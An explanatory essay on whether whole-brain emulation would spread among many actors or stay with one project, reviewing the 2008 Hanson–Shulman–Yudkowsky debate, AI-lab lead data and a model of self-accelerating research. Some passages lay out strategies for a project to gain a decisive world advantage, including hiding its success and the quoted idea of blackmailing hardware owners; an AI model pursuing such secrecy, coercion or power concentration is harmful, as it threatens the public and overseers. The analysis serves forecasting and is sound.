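# Would whole-brain emulation spread to many actors or stay with one project?

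## What would it mean for brain emulation to spread or to stay with one project?

Whole-brain emulation is a proposed technology for making a working copy of a particular person's brain on a computer. Researchers would scan the brain in fine detail, turn the scan into software, and run it on sufficiently fast hardware. If the copy were close enough to the original, it would behave as that person would, with the same skills and most of the same memories, and could do the same work. Each running copy is called an emulation, or an "em", "upload" or "bot" in older texts. No one has yet emulated the brain of a human or any other mammal, so every claim about who would control the technology is a forecast.

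One emulation of a good engineer could become a million good engineers as soon as someone had the hardware to run them. A project that could do this alone would have an enormous advantage, and people who have thought about it disagree on how long any project could stay alone. The dispute began on 22 November 2008 on the blog Overcoming Bias. The economist Robin Hanson posted a scenario in which competition and leaks keep rivals within about a year of the first success. Carl Shulman, a guest contributor, replied that the first project could set copies of its own researchers to work on better emulations and so pull away from everyone else. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, collected both posts along with many of the comments. (Eliezer Yudkowsky is an AI theorist who was arguing with Hanson at the time about whether machine intelligence would rise abruptly,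 or "go foom".)

The subject still interests some people, mostly those who worry about AI. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* (2026), a memo on the forum LessWrong, examines the hopes that emulation might be a safer route to very capable machines and that it might multiply trusted human thinking during a critical period. Both hopes depend in part on who would hold the technology.

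### What counts as an emulation

The usual starting point is a technical report by Sandberg and Bostrom (2008), *Whole Brain Emulation*, from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. It grew out of a workshop the institute held in May 2007 for specialists in neuroscience, brain scanning, computing and nanotechnology; Hanson attended. Sandberg and Bostrom called their roadmap a first draft. The workshop deliberately left out social and economic consequences, so the roadmap covers at length what a project would need but contains very little about who would end up with the result.

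Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish simulating a brain, which requires matching its behaviour, from emulating it, which also requires matching the internal process that produces the behaviour. Suppose a brain's state at time *t* is *x(t)*. Given some input *I*, a rule *f* determines the next state, *x(t+1) = f(I, x(t))*, and a rule *g* determines the output, *O(t) = g(x(t))*. A computer model has its own state and its own rules, *F* and *G*. The model simulates the brain if, given nearly the same starting state and the same input, it produces the same output within some tolerance. It emulates the brain only if *F* is the same rule as *f* once the states of the two systems are matched one-to-one.

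No model of a brain could meet a strict standard for emulation, because brains very probably contain chaotic dynamics, in which tiny differences at the start grow until two runs have nothing in common. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest a softer standard, which requires only that the model's errors be smaller than the brain's own noise. Such an emulation would diverge from the original person, but only in ways the person might have changed anyway.

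*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) gives an example that shows why the difference between emulating and imitating a person matters in practice. A language model trained on someone's diary could imitate the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it would probably make one up. An emulation would either have the memory or lack it. An employer who wants a particular engineer's judgement on a problem the engineer never wrote about therefore needs the emulation.

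Sandberg and Bostrom list several levels of success for brain emulation, from an inventory of the brain's parts to a continuation of the original person. The level that matters for control is "social role-fit", where the emulation can do everything that some ordinary human job requires. They treat consciousness and personal identity as further criteria, and Hanson's and Shulman's arguments about power don't depend on either.

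### The three inputs

Sandberg and Bostrom break brain emulation into scanning, translation and simulation. A project must therefore have a scan, a functional model and enough computing power.

The scan records the brain's structure, especially its connectome, the map of its neurons and their connections. The most likely methods destroy the brain. Technicians would preserve the tissue chemically, cut it into extremely thin slices and image every slice. Since the thinnest nerve fibres are around 50 nanometres across, the workshop's consensus was that the whole brain would need to be imaged at a resolution of about 5 by 5 by 50 nanometres.

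A scan records a brain's structure at one moment. The functional model supplies the rules for how each kind of neuron responds to input and how connections strengthen or weaken with use. Sandberg and Bostrom think a project could succeed without understanding how the brain produces thought, as long as it had a complete database of the brain's parts and the local rules that govern them. This assumption gives emulation its appeal, but it holds only if the brain has what they call scale separation, meaning that below some level of detail, finer events make no difference to how the whole behaves. Computers have scale separation, since one can copy a program's logic without tracking the electrons in the chip. Sandberg and Bostrom accept that whole-brain emulation is infeasible if brains lack it at every workable level.

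Computing power is the most familiar of the three, and estimates of it vary widely because nobody knows how much biological detail an emulation needs. In an informal poll, most workshop participants put the necessary level somewhere between networks of spiking neurons and the chemistry inside cells. For the simplest of these models, Sandberg and Bostrom estimated about 10^18 operations a second and 8,000 terabytes of memory. Adding the electrical behaviour of small compartments within each neuron raised the processing estimate to 10^22 operations a second, and adding chemical concentrations raised it to 10^25. That is a ten-million-fold range, so a machine that could run a large population of the simplest emulations could not run even one of the most detailed.

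Zanichelli and colleagues document that all three inputs had advanced a good deal by 2025. Laboratories had complete connectomes of adult fruit flies, and models of the worm *C. elegans* reproduced some of its behaviours. Large computing clusters had run very simplified networks at close to the scale of a human brain. Yet no method could record every spike from more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once, and working out what a neuron does from its structure alone remained unsolved. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation.

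### What a file can do that a person cannot

An emulation is software plus a stored state, so its holder can copy it, which no employer can do with a human worker. Training each new human surgeon takes decades. A copy of an emulated surgeon knows everything the original knew when it was copied, so the cost of another expert falls to the cost of the hardware that runs it.

The holder can also save an emulation and restore that earlier version if a copy breaks down, goes mad or just works poorly for a while. Sandberg and Bostrom mention backups chiefly as insurance for the individual, a route to "digital immortality". In the comments on Hanson's post, Shulman suggested using them to keep a whole workforce to its original aims.

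An emulation's speed can also be adjusted, within limits. James Miller, another guest in the 2008 debate, guessed that the first emulation might need ten seconds to think what a person thinks in one. More hardware or better software would let later ones run faster than people. The speed of light limits how far apart an emulation's processors can be. A signal takes about a millisecond to cross the brain along its fastest fibres, and light travels 300 kilometres in that time, so Sandberg and Bostrom conclude that the processors running one emulation at normal speed should be within 300 kilometres of each other. At a thousand times normal speed, the limit would be 300 metres. A very fast emulation would therefore have to run in one building or a few neighbouring ones, whereas a thousand copies at ordinary speed could be spread across the world.

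### Who builds, who owns the computers, and whose minds

People who say that emulation would be "concentrated" may mean that few actors can build emulations, that few actors own the computers that run them, or that the emulations are copies of only a few people. One of these can be true without the others.

Building emulations depends on the scan, the functional model and much practical know-how. A project could have all of these and own hardly any hardware. Miller imagined a group with $300 million to spend on computing. If it needed only a thousand hours to prove its emulation worked, it could rent roughly $3 billion worth of machines for that time. But a project that rents machines depends on their owners, and Shulman expected governments to step in well before a private firm could exploit such a discovery freely. Knowledge of how to build emulations might spread widely while a handful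 of states and cloud companies decided how many could run. Hanson considered a world in which legally free emulations rent their own hardware and face "eviction" if they fall behind on the payments.

Emulations could also come mostly from a few people, because one good scan is enough for any number of copies. Hanson (2009), in *Bad Emulation Advance*, thought there might be billions or even trillions of copies of the first person scanned. Copies of the first few people might already hold most of the jobs by the time a hundredth was scanned. Even so, Hanson commented below the post that a world populated mostly by copies of one human could still be very far from a "singleton".

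In *What is a Singleton?* (2005), Nick Bostrom defines his term "singleton" as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level, which can prevent any threat to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain, such as taxes and territory. A world dictatorship would qualify, and so would a democratic world republic whose citizens want different things. The definition doesn't depend on how alike the inhabitants are. A trillion copies of one accountant, working for competing firms and living under rival governments, would not form a singleton merely because they were copies of the same person. A government that scanned ten thousand very different citizens and kept everyone else from running emulations might well become one.

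If copies of one person stick together, whose minds are copied affects who holds power. Shulman thought copies would stick together, at least when a project had picked the original for loyalty, but Hanson doubted it. They disagreed about psychology and security, so counting the originals would not be enough to settle the question.

Here, diffusion means that many independent actors can make and run emulations soon after the first success. Concentration means that one project or government keeps that ability, or a decisive share of it, to itself. Both definitions cover making and running emulations, because an actor who can do only one depends on others. The lead is the time between the first project's success and when its nearest rival can do the same.

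### Speed is a separate matter

A fast take-off is a rise from roughly human-level machine minds to overwhelming capability within days to months, too quickly for others to respond. It is easy to hear this as a story about one project running away from the rest, and some definitions build that in. In LessWrong's *AI takeoff*, a hard take-off happens in "minutes, days, or months" and is also "local", which is a claim about where the capability sits. Once the two are joined in a definition, evidence that change would be quick starts to look like evidence that one actor would own it. Keeping them apart gives four possible outcomes:

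| | Concentration | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|
| Fast take-off | One project runs millions of copies on hardware it already controls and outgrows everyone else within weeks. | Dozens of projects succeed at nearly the same time, and emulations transform economies and armies before any government can react. |
| Slow rise | One government keeps the scans and the functional model to itself and widens its advantage over many years. | Emulations begin as costly specialists, many firms sell them, and they take over jobs as prices fall. |

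Shulman's scenario belongs at the top left. Hanson's belongs in the right-hand column, somewhere between the two rows, because he expected emulations to take months or years to gain acceptance. He then expected them to push the whole world economy into a much faster mode of growth, with many owners sharing in the gains.

People tend to forget the outcome in the bottom left. To reach it, a project would need what Bostrom calls a decisive strategic advantage, which EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* explains as a position strong enough to allow complete world domination. The definition doesn't require the project to gain that position quickly, and a 2019 essay by Daniel Kokotajlo describes how a soft, or gradual, take-off could still lead to it. The advantage is also relative to what everyone else has, so a technology that would have conquered the world in the year 1000 might achieve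 nothing today. If fifty projects had equally good emulations, none would have a decisive advantage, however fast they had all arrived.

The speed of the change still affects how likely one project is to dominate. In the comments on Katja Grace's *Superintelligence 7* (2014), part of an online reading group on Bostrom's book, Paul Christiano estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget that became 10,000 times as productive would command the equivalent of $10 trillion, only a modest fraction of world output. At 1,000 times, it would still be smaller than the world's militaries. He concluded that a decisive advantage would probably require a very rapid change, and above all one that surprised people, such as a sudden revaluation that left a company with 0.01 per cent of the world's resources holding 90 per cent. Another participant objected that a project wouldn't need to outproduce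 the whole world to dominate it, because an edge over the major armies might be enough. On that view, a short lead in emulation could be dangerous even if its holder remained a small part of the world economy.

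## Why might rivals be close behind the first success?

Hanson's case for a short lead is mostly a story about what investors would do. "Emulations Go Foom", the post that began the dispute, which Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint in full, follows an imagined race to build emulations from the first funding to the first sale. It assumes that no other kind of machine intelligence arrives in the meantime. Hanson offers no formal model and very little data, so his conclusion depends on how plausible each step is.

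### From the first investors to the first sale

An emulation has little direct value if it costs more to run, adjusted for speed, than any human worker's wages. Hanson thought exclusive rights to make one that undercuts most human wages would be worth many trillions of dollars, so society might gain from a trillion-dollar attempt with only a 1 per cent chance of success. But he didn't expect anyone to fund such an attempt, because investors would probably keep only a small part of the gain, and people who control that much money hear too many crazy claims to believe this one.

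Hanson expected dozens of groups to try once a 1 per cent chance of success cost less than a billion dollars. At a billion dollars an attempt, investors would spend an average of $100 billion for each success, far less than the trillions it would be worth. If each attempt cost a trillion dollars, they would spend $100 trillion per success, roughly the world's annual output.

Most of these projects would fail within a decade, because few investors put up with losses for longer than that, and the failures would teach others what not to try. Eventually one project would produce an emulation that was clearly sane and cooperative. Even if it were very expensive to run, the news would draw enormous investment into the field. Rivals who had chosen a different method would have to retool before they could copy the successful one. But Hanson couldn't imagine very many different methods, so he found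 it hard to see how the leader could be much more than a year ahead.

The leader would next have to make emulations cheaper by trying shortcuts and checking after each one that the emulation stayed sane. Hanson expected the cost to fall quickly by several orders of magnitude and then more slowly. A few key insights might bring large savings, but most would come from many small improvements. Some project would start selling when its costs fell well below the wages of a profession whose members it could scan. Regulators and customers might then take months or years to accept the product.

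By that time the leader might have changed. The first team to emulate a person might not be the first to sell emulations, and the first to sell might not become the cheapest seller. Each stage takes different abilities, including good relations with suppliers and regulators. Hanson thought the winners might make many trillions of dollars, and that a leading nation might dominate the world as much as Britain once did. But he didn't see how anyone could go further and take over the world without a strong world government or a powerful cartel.

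Investors have since become willing to commit sums close to the one Hanson thought out of reach. Anthropic has commitments of $895 billion for computing and OpenAI has $750 billion, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, a newsletter comparison of the two companies. Hanson could still be right about the 1 per cent gamble, since both companies already had products that sell, with revenue running at about $81 billion and $70 billion a year. But after a success, investors might commit far more than the billions he pictured, and the leader could raise that money too.

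Hanson's numbers also imply, though he didn't say so, that a group that succeeded would usually be the only one. If fifty groups each make an independent attempt with a 1 per cent chance of success, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.99^50, or about 39 per cent, but the chance that two or more succeed is only about 9 per cent. Real attempts wouldn't be independent, because the projects would share many obstacles. A project that ran out of money might also have most of a working system. Still, Hanson expects rivals to be close behind mainly because they can copy the leader, so how close they are depends heavily on how fast information gets out.

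### Leaks

Hanson thought the largest leads in history arose where copying was nearly impossible. Life gained a vast lead over nonlife, and humans over other animals, mainly because their innovations could hardly spread across those boundaries. A chimpanzee couldn't acquire a human brain by watching someone use one, but a hunter could take up farming by watching his neighbours plant grain and getting some seed. Farmers and industrialists therefore had much smaller leads than the first humans did, and Hanson expected emulation projects' innovations to leak to others too.

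In a post six days before the one on emulation, also included in Hanson and Yudkowsky, Hanson listed factors that affect how far the best competitor gets ahead. The gap widens when resources are unequal, when one win makes the next easier, and when designs are "lumpy," meaning that their quality depends on a few crucial choices. Leaks narrow the gap, especially when competitors share technical standards and so can understand what leaks. It also narrows when competitors need one another's products, because some of the winner's gains then go to its suppliers. Having more competitors also brings the second-best closer to the best.

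Shulman replied that firms quite commonly keep technical secrets for at least a few months, and that armed forces have kept them much longer when the people involved supported the cause. Hanson answered that he had never said secrets are always lost, only that human projects leak far more than humans did to chimpanzees. That is surely true but weak, because the human lead over chimpanzees has lasted for millions of years, and a project could keep a secret for twenty years and still be extremely leaky by comparison. Hanson's own example of Britain also counts against a short lead, since industrial methods spread to other countries but Britain still had time to build an empire. The argument from leaks is good evidence against a permanent lead, but it doesn't show that rivals would be only a year behind.

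### Engelbart's better tools

Ten days before the emulation post, Hanson described an imaginary company called UberTool. Its staff improve a set of tools, use them to make better ones, and repeat this in private until they can enter and dominate most industries. His historical example was Douglas Engelbart, best known for inventing the computer mouse, who he thought had come closer to trying this than anyone else he knew.

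In 1962 Engelbart proposed using computers to build tools that would help people improve the tools themselves, and he then led a team that worked on this for years. In 1968 the team showed the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals in San Francisco. Hanson asked what odds an observer should have given this team of taking over the world, since it understood the century's most powerful invention early and had a plan for improving its own methods. Engelbart lost most of his funding in the early 1970s and the team dispersed. Its tools hadn't made it radically productive, even at improving tools. Hanson doubted that a glimpse of modern software would have helped the team much, because most tools need thousands of small insights to work well, and these usually come from a large community of builders and users.

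Engelbart's project is only one case, and it is an imperfect match for emulation. He demonstrated his work in public, which a project seeking a decisive advantage would be unlikely to do. His tools also left him with the same human staff, no faster or more numerous than before. Yudkowsky thought the important difference was how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its next round of work. He added that competitors racing for a single great prize will share less than Engelbart did with fellow scientists. Hanson replied that he saw no more cumulative advantage in AIs than in human teams with good tools. Shulman's argument about emulated researchers bears on this disagreement because those researchers would be both the project's product and its staff.

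The example does support the narrower point that being first with the right idea can be worth little if the product also needs many small fixes. An emulation probably would need them, at least while projects are trying to bring the cost down.

### Many approaches, or one hidden insight

The one-year estimate assumes there are few workable approaches, which Hanson believed because he couldn't imagine many. The specialists at Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop disagreed about how much biological detail an emulation needs, and well-funded projects could easily disagree too. A rival might build a thousand microscopes to record the shapes of neurons, then learn that the successful project had also mapped particular molecules at each connection. The rival would have to replace or adapt its equipment and perhaps scan another brain. Money would speed this up, but it might still take well over a year.

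A single insight could also produce a long lead for as long as it stayed secret, but some insights would be hard to keep secret. Suppose a project discovered that its emulations worked just as well without simulating the chemistry inside each cell. By Sandberg and Bostrom's estimates, each emulation would then need about 10^22 operations a second instead of 10^25, a thousandfold reduction. An employee who left could pass on the discovery in one sentence. Competitors might even guess it from how many emulations the project ran on hardware of a known size.

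Thousands of small improvements are harder to steal, but a rival can have a working product without some of them. The longest-lasting secret would probably be craft knowledge that every project needs and only a few dozen people have. It is quite plausible that emulation would depend on such knowledge, since Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that fewer than 500 people work on it directly. How long the secret lasted would depend greatly on whether those few dozen people were free to change employers.

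Yudkowsky also disputed that a project could cut costs quickly by trial and error. In comments that he and Hanson reprint, he argued that nobody could make an emulation hundreds or thousands of times more efficient without understanding how it works, and that a team with this understanding could also upgrade the minds. Hanson replied that the first emulation would probably be far more detailed than necessary, so the early savings would come from removing detail. The wide range of hardware estimates makes this reasonable. Hanson's argument fails if the first project succeeds with a very simple model, because there would be little left to remove and the next large saving may well require the understanding Yudkowsky described.

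### A leader that does not sell

A project's lead is the time before anyone else learns of its success plus the time rivals need after that. Hanson's estimate is about the second period. If a project hid its emulation for eighteen months and rivals then needed a year, its lead would be two and a half years. Hanson expected the first period to be short because the project would find sales revenue too tempting to give up, even though selling would risk more leaks.

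Shulman thought a company that cared only about profit might prefer to wait. In his replies, also in Hanson and Yudkowsky, he argued that selling the technology would mean losing sole control of it, since intellectual property is insecure, and that competition would then drive down the returns. Some time spent improving emulations in private could make the company's asset much more valuable. It needn't go without income in the meantime, either. Very fast emulations could write books, games and music for sale through an ordinary website, without customers learning who had made them. Yudkowsky pointed out that many information companies already keep their source code private and sell what it produces. (Shulman treated all this as a fallback, since he expected nationalisation.)

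Hanson objected that a company's own emulations aren't cheap for it to use, because it gives up the rent it could have earned from an outside customer (an opportunity cost). James Miller added that a rival with good long-term prospects could borrow against them, so the leader's profits wouldn't give it a financial advantage. Both points are sound when everyone knows that emulation works. If the leader has kept its success secret, a rival's backers still think the rival has a 1 per cent chance of success, and they will lend accordingly.

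There is now a little evidence on what companies gain by temporarily keeping their best technology to themselves. *Living One Model Ahead*, by the pseudonymous newsletter writer Liberty (2026), quotes Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's programming product Codex, on the company's Astra model. Sottiaux called it "probably our biggest competitive advantage" before its general release. He wrote that productivity had jumped so much that OpenAI moved some of its plans forward by six months. This is an executive's account of his own company's product, but it supports Shulman's view that private use can be very valuable. OpenAI still released the model, as Hanson would have predicted.

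### How far ahead AI companies get

AI companies offer the best current test of Hanson's claim that leads stay small in a leaky, well-funded field. On Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one, OpenAI had a clear lead in early 2023. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives OpenAI's best model 1,322 points at that time and Google's 1,117. Under the usual rating formula, a model that is *d* points ahead should win 1/(1 + 10^(−*d*/400)) of the votes, so OpenAI's model would have won about 76 per cent against Google's. By March 2026 Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI ranked in that order, all within 22 points of each other, and Anthropic's model would have won only about 53 per cent against OpenAI's. OpenAI had lost its lead within three years, much as Hanson expected of emulation projects.

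Arena scores are imperfect, and Stanford HAI warns that companies may tune their models to the site. But the top models also score close together on a broader index that the research group Epoch AI builds from many tests. In October 2026, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI both scored 169 and Google's newest scored 166. A Google model from early September had scored only 157.

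Another way to measure a lead is by how long it takes before anyone can download an equally good model. Companies such as OpenAI keep their models' weights, the numbers a model learns in training, on their own computers. Others publish the weights, so anyone with enough hardware can run these "open-weight" models. For each new open-weight model, *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. By this measure, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was 71 days behind, and the Chinese models DeepSeek-R1 and Kimi K3 were 130 and 95 days behind. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one was 177 days behind.

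Other estimates of the lag are similar. Epoch AI found an average of four months from January 2026, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts it at about 4.4 months, measured by the length of tasks that models can complete. The lag is longer in some fields, such as cybersecurity, where Mantell and Stewart report six to seven months. It may also be longer in general than public tests suggest, because developers can train models to do well on tests whose questions they have seen. *How far behind are open models*, a LessWrong comparison of public and private tests, found that the public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Doubling Epoch AI's average gives eight months, which is still within Hanson's year.

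These figures count from a closed model's public release. Raschka notes that the companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, in which case their lead over open-weight developers is longer by however long they waited to release them. The effect on the gaps between the leading companies is harder to judge, because all of them may have unreleased models.

Overall the record favours Hanson. *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later review of the predictions the two men made in passing during their debate, also judges that Hanson probably did a little better, though its verdict depends on how much weight each topic gets. However, the record comes from a field in which the leaders sell their products, and customers' access to those products helps rivals catch up.

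### Learning from a rival's answers

One way rivals can catch up is distillation. Developers put questions to a stronger model, keep the useful answers, and train their own model to produce similar ones. They don't need the stronger model's weights. For *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (AsiaOne, 2026), Reuters journalists reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents on the practice. In one paper, from November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University describe selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 model. They had a second OpenAI model translate them, assembled 10,750 training examples in two languages, and used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team pays for an expensive answer once and can then reuse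 it many times.

People disagree about how much distillation explains the narrow gap between Chinese and American models. A US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason the gap has narrowed. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work said it was one factor among several, along with better engineering, algorithms and data. Distillation can't reproduce everything a leading model can do, and developers still need a lot of computing power. The Shanghai researchers warned that relying on it too heavily could leave developers waiting for other people's breakthroughs. American developers also borrow from Chinese ones. Hsiao (2026) reports in *US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* that prominent American developers now build products on Chinese open models.

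Distillation would be much less useful to a rival in emulation. A company could hire an emulated engineer, record her answers and train a language model to imitate her, perhaps well enough for many jobs. But the answers wouldn't contain her connectome or the functional model, so the company would be no closer to emulating anyone. It would have to get the leader's methods from former staff, publications or spies, or obtain an emulation file. If the thief could run it, a stolen file could make up for not having the methods, because it would hold a complete worker.

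An unfinished emulation would also probably be worth less than a language model that trails the best. A language model four months behind the best still has plenty of customers, and their money helps pay for the next one. An emulation four months from working might be mad or incoherent, and then nobody would hire it. Its developers would need patient investors until it worked, and a well-placed rival could run out of money a few months before it would have succeeded.

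If a laboratory produced a convincing emulation of a mouse and let other people examine it, investors would have much better evidence that emulation works than they do in Hanson's story, where the rush begins only with a human emulation. Dozens of groups might then be trying the same methods on human brains before any of them had finished, and there is a good chance that others would be close behind the first to finish.

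## Could emulated researchers turn a short lead into a lasting one?

A rival that succeeds a few months late might never catch up if the leader uses those months well. Shulman (2008), in *Brain Emulation and Hard Takeoff*, argued that the leader would use them to run copies of its own researchers. Shulman pointed out that one of the copies' first jobs could be to make better emulations, whereas Hanson had treated a finished emulation mainly as something to sell.

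### When a copy costs less than a new hire

A billion-dollar project might employ thousands of scientists and engineers, some much better than others, who learn a great deal while building a working prototype. Shulman applied Hanson's comparison of an emulation's running costs with human wages to the project's own staff. Once an emulated engineer costs less than a human one, the project has little reason to hire outsiders or collaborate with competitors. The project can also have an emulation study an unfamiliar field at high speed and then make copies of that emulation. From then on, the research is limited by computing hardware rather than by the supply of human experts.

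Shulman also had a reason to think the extra workers would find plenty to do. Emulations come to cost less than human wages only because a few thousand people have been reducing their cost, so those people must still have been finding useful improvements, at a human pace, shortly before. This doesn't quite prove that more remain, since the improvement that brought the cost below wages might have been the last easy one, but it would be a coincidence if progress ran out at exactly that point.

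Some invented figures show how much the hardware matters. Suppose 2,000 people worked for ten years to produce the first cheap emulation, which makes 20,000 researcher-years. A project that could run 5,000 copies at ordinary human speed would need four years to repeat that work. A project with a million copies would need about a week. Shulman thought a government could give its project a large share of the nation's server farms and run many millions of copies at once.

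A million people working for a week would get less done than 2,000 people working for ten years, however, because many steps have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Shulman answers that a project can use its hardware to run emulations faster, as well as to run more of them. A team that thinks a thousand times faster than humans could do ten years of thinking in under four days, if the hardware can run that fast. But faster thinking wouldn't make living tissue respond any sooner, and technicians would still need time to slice and image another brain. Shulman's argument is therefore strongest for improvements that emulations can test entirely in software, such as leaving out unnecessary biological detail.

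He was less convincing on how a private firm might get the hardware. He suggested that, besides selling books and games anonymously, the firm could secretly approach a few dozen billionaires and chief executives who control server farms. It could prove its success without giving its name, for example by producing a complex original text immediately on request. It could then win these people over with promises, or blackmail them. But any of them could give the secret away, and a firm running a million minds would have trouble hiding its electricity use.

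### A formula for research that speeds itself up

Shulman described the process with three quantities. The stock of knowledge, *s*, is the number of researcher-years that people or emulations have spent on improving emulation design. The hardware base, *h*, is the amount of computing the project has. The efficiency, *e*, is the number of emulated researchers that one unit of hardware can run. The project therefore has *h·e* researchers at work, and its knowledge grows at the rate

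*ds/dt = h·e(s)*

Efficiency depends on knowledge, because the emulated researchers are working on ways to run more researchers on the same machines. Shulman held hardware, *h*, fixed in the short run, since building new computers takes longer than installing new software.

He observed that knowledge would double at a steady pace only if efficiency were a very specific function of it. That function is *e = k·s*, where *e* is efficiency, *s* is knowledge and *k* is a constant. Knowledge then grows exponentially and doubles every *T = ln 2/(h·k)* years, where *h* is the amount of hardware, so ten times the hardware would cut the doubling time to a tenth. Shulman wrote that with much less hardware, progress would slow to a crawl, and that with ten times as much there would be "an immediate explosion of improvement in software".

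He was right that progress would be much faster, but in his own formula, a project with ten times the hardware only goes through the same stages in a tenth of the time. If improvements get harder to find as knowledge grows, the project reaches the hard ones sooner and then slows down as any other project would. Whether a lead lasts depends mostly on how much extra efficiency each addition to knowledge brings.

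### Two projects a year apart

Neither Shulman nor Hanson gave a formula for how efficiency (*e*) depends on knowledge (*s*). A simple illustration is *e = k·s^p*, where *k* and *p* are constants. If a project quadruples its knowledge, its efficiency doubles when *p* is 1/2, quadruples when *p* is 1, and grows eightfold when *p* is 3/2. Nobody knows the right value of *p* for emulation, and it would probably change as the work went on.

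Suppose two projects have equal hardware and follow the same rule, but one starts a year after the other. The later project always has the knowledge the leader had a year earlier. When *p* is 1, the leader's knowledge is always 2^(1/*T*) times its rival's, where *T* is the doubling time in years. This ratio is 16 if knowledge doubles every three months, but only about 1.07 if it doubles every ten years, in which case a one-year lead gives little advantage.

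The table gives the ratio for three values of *p*, with years counted from the leader's success. In the fast cases, both projects start at a rate that would double their knowledge in three months if it held steady. In the slow cases, doubling would take ten years at the starting rate.

| Value of *p* | Fast, after 1 year | Fast, after 10 years | Slow, after 1 year | Slow, after 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
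| 1/2 | 5.7 | 1.2 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
| 1 | 16 | 16 | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| 3/2 | no limit | no limit | 1.07 | 1.11 |

When *p* is below 1, the ratio shrinks towards 1. With a fast start and *p* at 1/2, the leader has 5.7 times as much knowledge when its rival begins, but ten years after its own success it has only about 10 per cent more researchers than the rival. When *p* is above 1, the leader pulls further ahead. With a fast start and *p* at 3/2, its knowledge becomes infinite in less than nine months, before the rival has even started. Knowledge can't really become infinite, so the formula must break down before then, but the leader would reach that point first. With a slow start, the formula takes almost 29 years to reach infinity, which leaves rivals plenty of time to respond.

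Hanson expected several orders of magnitude of reductions in computation to come easily and the rest to be hard. If so, *p* might be high at first and then fall below 1. There is also a limit to how little computation an emulation can use. Suppose the first one needs 10^22 operations a second and no workable design needs fewer than 10^18, two of the figures Sandberg and Bostrom estimated for different levels of detail. Efficiency could then improve ten-thousand-fold, or about 13 doublings. At three months each, the leader would reach the limit after a little over three years, and its rival would reach it a year later. By then the leader would have lost its advantage in efficiency, though it might have used the time to gain a different one.

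Shulman suggested that emulated researchers might quickly write a superhuman AI. In the comments on *Emulations Go Foom*, he asked Hanson to imagine a researcher who could study for a hundred years in eight hours and then split into a million copies, each running a thousand times faster than a person. He asked whether these copies would really be unable to write a superhuman AI within a month. Hanson had said in his post that, judging by his own experience in AI, he expected such problems to be very hard, though a very rich society might manage them. Studying at that pace would mean running about 110,000 times faster than a human, so Shulman was assuming extraordinary hardware as well as extraordinary researchers.

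The leader could also gain an advantage in hardware, which matters even when improvements keep getting harder. If *p* is 1/2 and the leader always has twice its rival's hardware, its knowledge settles at four times the rival's instead of drifting back towards equality. If *p* is 1, the gap keeps growing. For example, if the leader doubles its knowledge every three months and a rival with half the hardware takes six, the leader's relative advantage quadruples every year. So a project could turn a temporary lead in knowledge into a lasting one by using its early profits, or its government's help, to secure more computers than anyone else.

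### If the rival can copy

The two projects in this calculation learn nothing from each other, which is unrealistic if information leaks as much as Hanson expected. Suppose instead that the rival can obtain everything the leader knows, including how to make the first emulation, after a delay of *d* years. If the rival also has equal hardware, it will always be *d* years behind. As long as *d* is shorter than the original lead, the size of that lead no longer matters. When *p* is 1, the leader's knowledge is 2^(*d*/*T*) times the rival's.

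If knowledge doubles every three months, the ratio falls from 16 to about 2.5 with a four-month delay, and to about 1.26 with a one-month delay. Four months is roughly the average lag between closed and open-weight AI models. If the delay is longer than a year, the rival does better by relying on its own work.

This puts Hanson's argument about leaks in numerical form and shows how fast the leaks have to be. A four-month delay leaves the rival only slightly behind if knowledge doubles every ten years, but it leaves the leader 16 times ahead if knowledge doubles every month. That is the same lead a one-year delay gave when knowledge doubled every three months. Spies and departing employees mostly work at human speed, but the research they are trying to copy might move faster. When *p* is above 1, even a short delay may be too long, because the leader's advantage keeps growing until the formula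 breaks down.

The length of the lead depends on how well a project could guard its files and whether emulated staff would leak as much as human staff do. These factors matter about as much as who succeeds first.

### What an emulated researcher costs its owner

In his first comment on Shulman's post, Hanson called the argument "a basic economic confusion" without discussing the formula. (Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint the exchange in the same volume as *Emulations Go Foom*.) A project that sells emulations for more than they cost makes a profit, he wrote, but being rich doesn't make it better than other rich investors at finding new ways to get richer. It can spend its profits on research, but so can everyone else with money, and being better at making emulations doesn't necessarily make it better at finding ways to make them cheaper.

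Yudkowsky replied that this left out the emulated researchers, since whoever had the cheapest emulations would get the cheapest research. Hanson told him to review the concept of opportunity cost. Yudkowsky accepted that the leader would give something up by using its own emulations, but said the leader would get them "wholesale instead of retail" and that this advantage would compound.

Besides the lost rent, Hanson later pointed to how companies behave. If they gained much by supplying themselves at wholesale prices, he argued, they would form large cooperatives and buy wholesale from one another. In practice, he said, conglomerates tend to suffer from inefficient internal pricing, and most would do better if broken up.

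Shulman thought Hanson was answering a more general claim than his own, which was about the first project to have cost-effective emulations, while nobody else had them. That project could rent hardware and run emulated researchers on it, so each dollar would buy it far more research than anyone else could get. Selling the technology would end this advantage, because intellectual property is hard to protect.

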